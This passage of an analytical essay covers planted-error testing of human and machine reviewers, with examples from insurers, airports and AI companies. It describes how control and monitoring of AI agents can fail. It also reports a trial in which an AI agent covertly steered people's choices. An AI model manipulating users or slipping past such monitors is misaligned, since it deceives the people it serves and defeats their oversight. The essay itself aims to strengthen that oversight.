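Software already records how long a review takes and how often reviewers say no, so both figures are far easier to collect than a catch rate. But as Mitchell and colleagues warn, both become unreliable once people have a reason to aim for them (Goodhart's law).

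Requiring doctors to spend at least two minutes on each insurance denial would help somewhat, because batch signing would save the insurer much less. Cigna's doctors would have needed 10,000 hours for their 300,000 denials instead of 100. But a doctor could comply by opening a file and answering email for two minutes, and the log would look like that of a careful review. The rule would also slow down an expert who can settle an easy case in 30 seconds and needs the time for a hard one.

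A target rejection rate is worse, because it becomes more harmful as the AI improves. Suppose reviewers must reject 5% of 1,000 proposals. If 50 are bad, a perfect reviewer meets the target by rejecting only those. If a better model makes only ten bad proposals, the same reviewer must also reject 40 good ones. A careless reviewer can meet the target by rejecting 50 at random, which on average stops one bad proposal for every 2,000 reviewed.

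A target rejection rate also doesn't distinguish deference from justified agreement. The EDPS reports that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. Ordering officers to disagree more often wouldn't reveal whether they had stopped judging for themselves. The law can accidentally create pressure to disagree. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) relays official advice that human reviewers should not "routinely" apply a system's recommendation. A nervous employer could respond by asking staff to overturn a few decisions each month. It is safer to use review times and rejection rates to trigger a planted-error test, with no reward or penalty attached to the numbers.

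### Reserved actions and second machines

Some actions are dangerous enough that no general permission should cover them, which is the idea behind Claude Code's hard denies. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to disclose which decisions they will never delegate to AI, such as starting a large training run, deploying a model inside the company or weakening the oversight of agents. They report that Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions but has not said which.

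When an action is reserved for human approval, people keep control in the narrow sense that the AI can't proceed until someone agrees. This preserves safety only if that person would refuse a bad proposal. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people chose, 86% of the time, the option their AI agent was covertly promoting, though some would presumably have chosen it anyway. They suggest planting flawed proposals among the reserved decisions and counting how many the reviewers override.

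This would work for decisions that come up every week. But a company may approve a large training run only a few times a year, so collecting even 13 planted proposals would take years, and each would have to deceive senior staff about a very expensive project. For rare decisions, a parallel version of what the EDPS calls the "four-eyes principle" is more practical. Two people judge the proposal without knowing each other's answer. If neither sees the AI's recommendation first, the company also learns whether they would have reached the same conclusion on their own.

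Having a second machine check the first preserves safety more than human control, because it can prevent a great deal of damage while people take no part in the individual decisions. People keep some control if they write the checker's rules, test it with planted errors and can overrule it.

The quality of such checks varies widely. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but together the systems caught 93. A checker built on a different model may therefore add more protection than a second copy of the same one. Litvak didn't count false positives, so the combined systems might also raise many false alarms. In all seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Human reviewers have a similar weakness,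 as the cases of Cigna and Centrelink showed.

A machine reviewer doesn't get bored, but how much it catches can depend on how much checking someone chooses to pay for. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude model searched company accounts for planted defects, looking up one line at a time. It caught a third of the defects with one lookup and all of them with nine. A company under pressure to save money could cut the number of lookups as quietly as it raises a human reviewer's quota, so the machine reviewer needs its own planted-error tests.

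Machines also do best at recognising failures that people have already described. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes an automated observer that searches an AI agent's output every day for known kinds of plausible-looking failure, some of which had previously gone unnoticed for up to 60 days. When the developers tested it on four incidents they had held back from its design, it detected none of them. In an earlier study of 22 incidents in the same line of work, people looking at the output as users discovered about 70%. An organisation that lets people stop looking because a machine does the routine checks loses its best source of warnings about new kinds of failure.

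### Planted weapons at airports

Airports have the longest record with planted errors. Many use threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The system records whether the screener reports it and gives immediate feedback. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that, under EU rules, screeners at many airports who score below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. At the European airport they studied, screeners caught 88% of the projected threats.

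That is far above the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers stopped, but the figures come from very different tasks. Screeners are trained to look for threats, and that is their whole job. Some projected images are also too easy. When 51 screeners rated a sample of 600, they judged 34% to contain a visible flaw or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying in the open where no terrorist would leave it. The share was 65% for images of loose items in a tray and only 8% for threats inside a bag. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the scores probably overstate how many real threats screeners would find. They still consider the scores useful for comparing screeners, because people who do well on projected images also do better in certification tests.

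Planting threats may improve detection as well as measure it. Screeners almost never meet a real bomb, and people tend to overlook things they rarely see. FMLink's *Training with repeated rare events could improve security screening* (2013) describes a simulated video surveillance experiment in which participants missed about 45% of threats when only two appeared in two hours. One of the researchers suggested that guards could improve through repetition. Planted errors could give the same practice to a doctor or programmer reviewing a queue where nearly everything is harmless. But too many might make detection worse. In advice on fake phishing emails, which organisations send to test staff, the ICO warned that people may become complacent or disengaged if the exercise comes too often.

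The measurement itself can decay, as it did in the United States. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) requires its airport directors to check projection scores every month and retrain officers who fall below a target. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that nearly 14% of airports had reported no results for the 2013 fiscal year. The TSA blamed new X-ray machines with incompatible software, on which it had switched projection off for an extended period. It had no procedure for identifying airports that failed to report, and it did not analyse the results nationally for trends. GAO (2016) recommended that airports submit the data as required, and later recorded that the TSA had complied.

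In covert tests in 2015, government inspectors tried to get through checkpoints with disabled handguns and simulated explosives hidden on their bodies. Testimony quoted at a U.S. House hearing listed failures of technology, procedure and people. Projected images of baggage could not have exposed these failures, because the inspectors carried nothing suspicious in their bags.

The airport evidence therefore supports using planted errors to find weak reviewers and give them practice. It doesn't show how many attacks this has prevented, since real attacks are too rare to count. The covert tests also suggest where to plant errors in an AI company. If a tester gives faulty code only to the human reviewer, the result doesn't account for flaws that the automated monitors fail to pass on. Pistillo and colleagues would place flaws throughout the agents' work and count those that get past both the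 monitors and the people.

### Who would run and pay for the tests

An organisation that tests its own reviewers has reasons to plant easy errors, especially if a bad result would force it to hire more people. British airports partly avoid this problem by using tests made by QinetiQ, a defence contractor. Its *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* describes how the company creates the threat items for the national scheme and checks the finished image libraries for the aviation regulator and the transport ministry. US regulators also make clinical laboratories process samples whose contents only the tester knows, and laboratories that don't take part face sanctions, as Pistillo and colleagues note.

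A similar division of labour would suit AI. An independent tester would write the errors and keep them secret, the organisation using the AI would pay, and the regulator would set the limit and receive the raw results. Charging the organisation is fair because it gets the savings from automation. If each error takes an hour to write, insert and withdraw, giving each of 20 reviewers 109 different errors would take 2,180 hours, more than a year's work for one person. Using the same 109 errors for all 20 would take 109 hours, but it would work only if the reviewers didn't warn each other. Even that would be too much for a small clinic, so clinics would need a shared library of errors, like the airports' image libraries.

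For the leading AI companies, Pistillo and colleagues propose that a US government body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, write the standard and that outside or government assessors examine the companies' results. Nobody has published a test that plants errors to see whether the staff who review the monitors' flags catch them. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not evaluate its human review step extensively, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work. The evaluators now embedded in both companies are well placed to run such a test, but they work there by agreement. When the research group METR assessed Anthropic, redactions hid most of the decisive evidence from readers of the published version, and a planned check of how much computing power went to safety work was dropped midway. A legal right to plant errors and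 publish the catch rate would be harder to negotiate away than access by agreement.

British regulators have partly addressed this problem for ordinary employers. In *Human review*, part of its audit guidance, the ICO expects organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload and to log every decision the reviewers override. It also suggests "mystery shopping", but only as an option to consider. In this exercise, someone feeds reviewers deliberately misleading information to see whether their involvement is meaningful. In its *ADM impact assessment* (2026), the ICO found evidence that organisations apply the requirement of meaningful involvement inconsistently. Making mystery shopping compulsory for the most consequential decisions, such as refusing a loan or a medical claim, would be a modest next step.

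Only the company that sells a coding agent can test a programmer who works alone with it. The company could occasionally show a harmless fake command in a real session, as Anthropic did with its paid testers, and tell the user afterwards. However, users might resent this, and the seller gains commercially if they do badly on the tests. Testing covers even less when agents from different organisations deal with one another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that failures can then arise from interactions beyond any single organisation's controls, so a bank could test its own reviewers and still learn nothing about the people overseeing the other party's agent.
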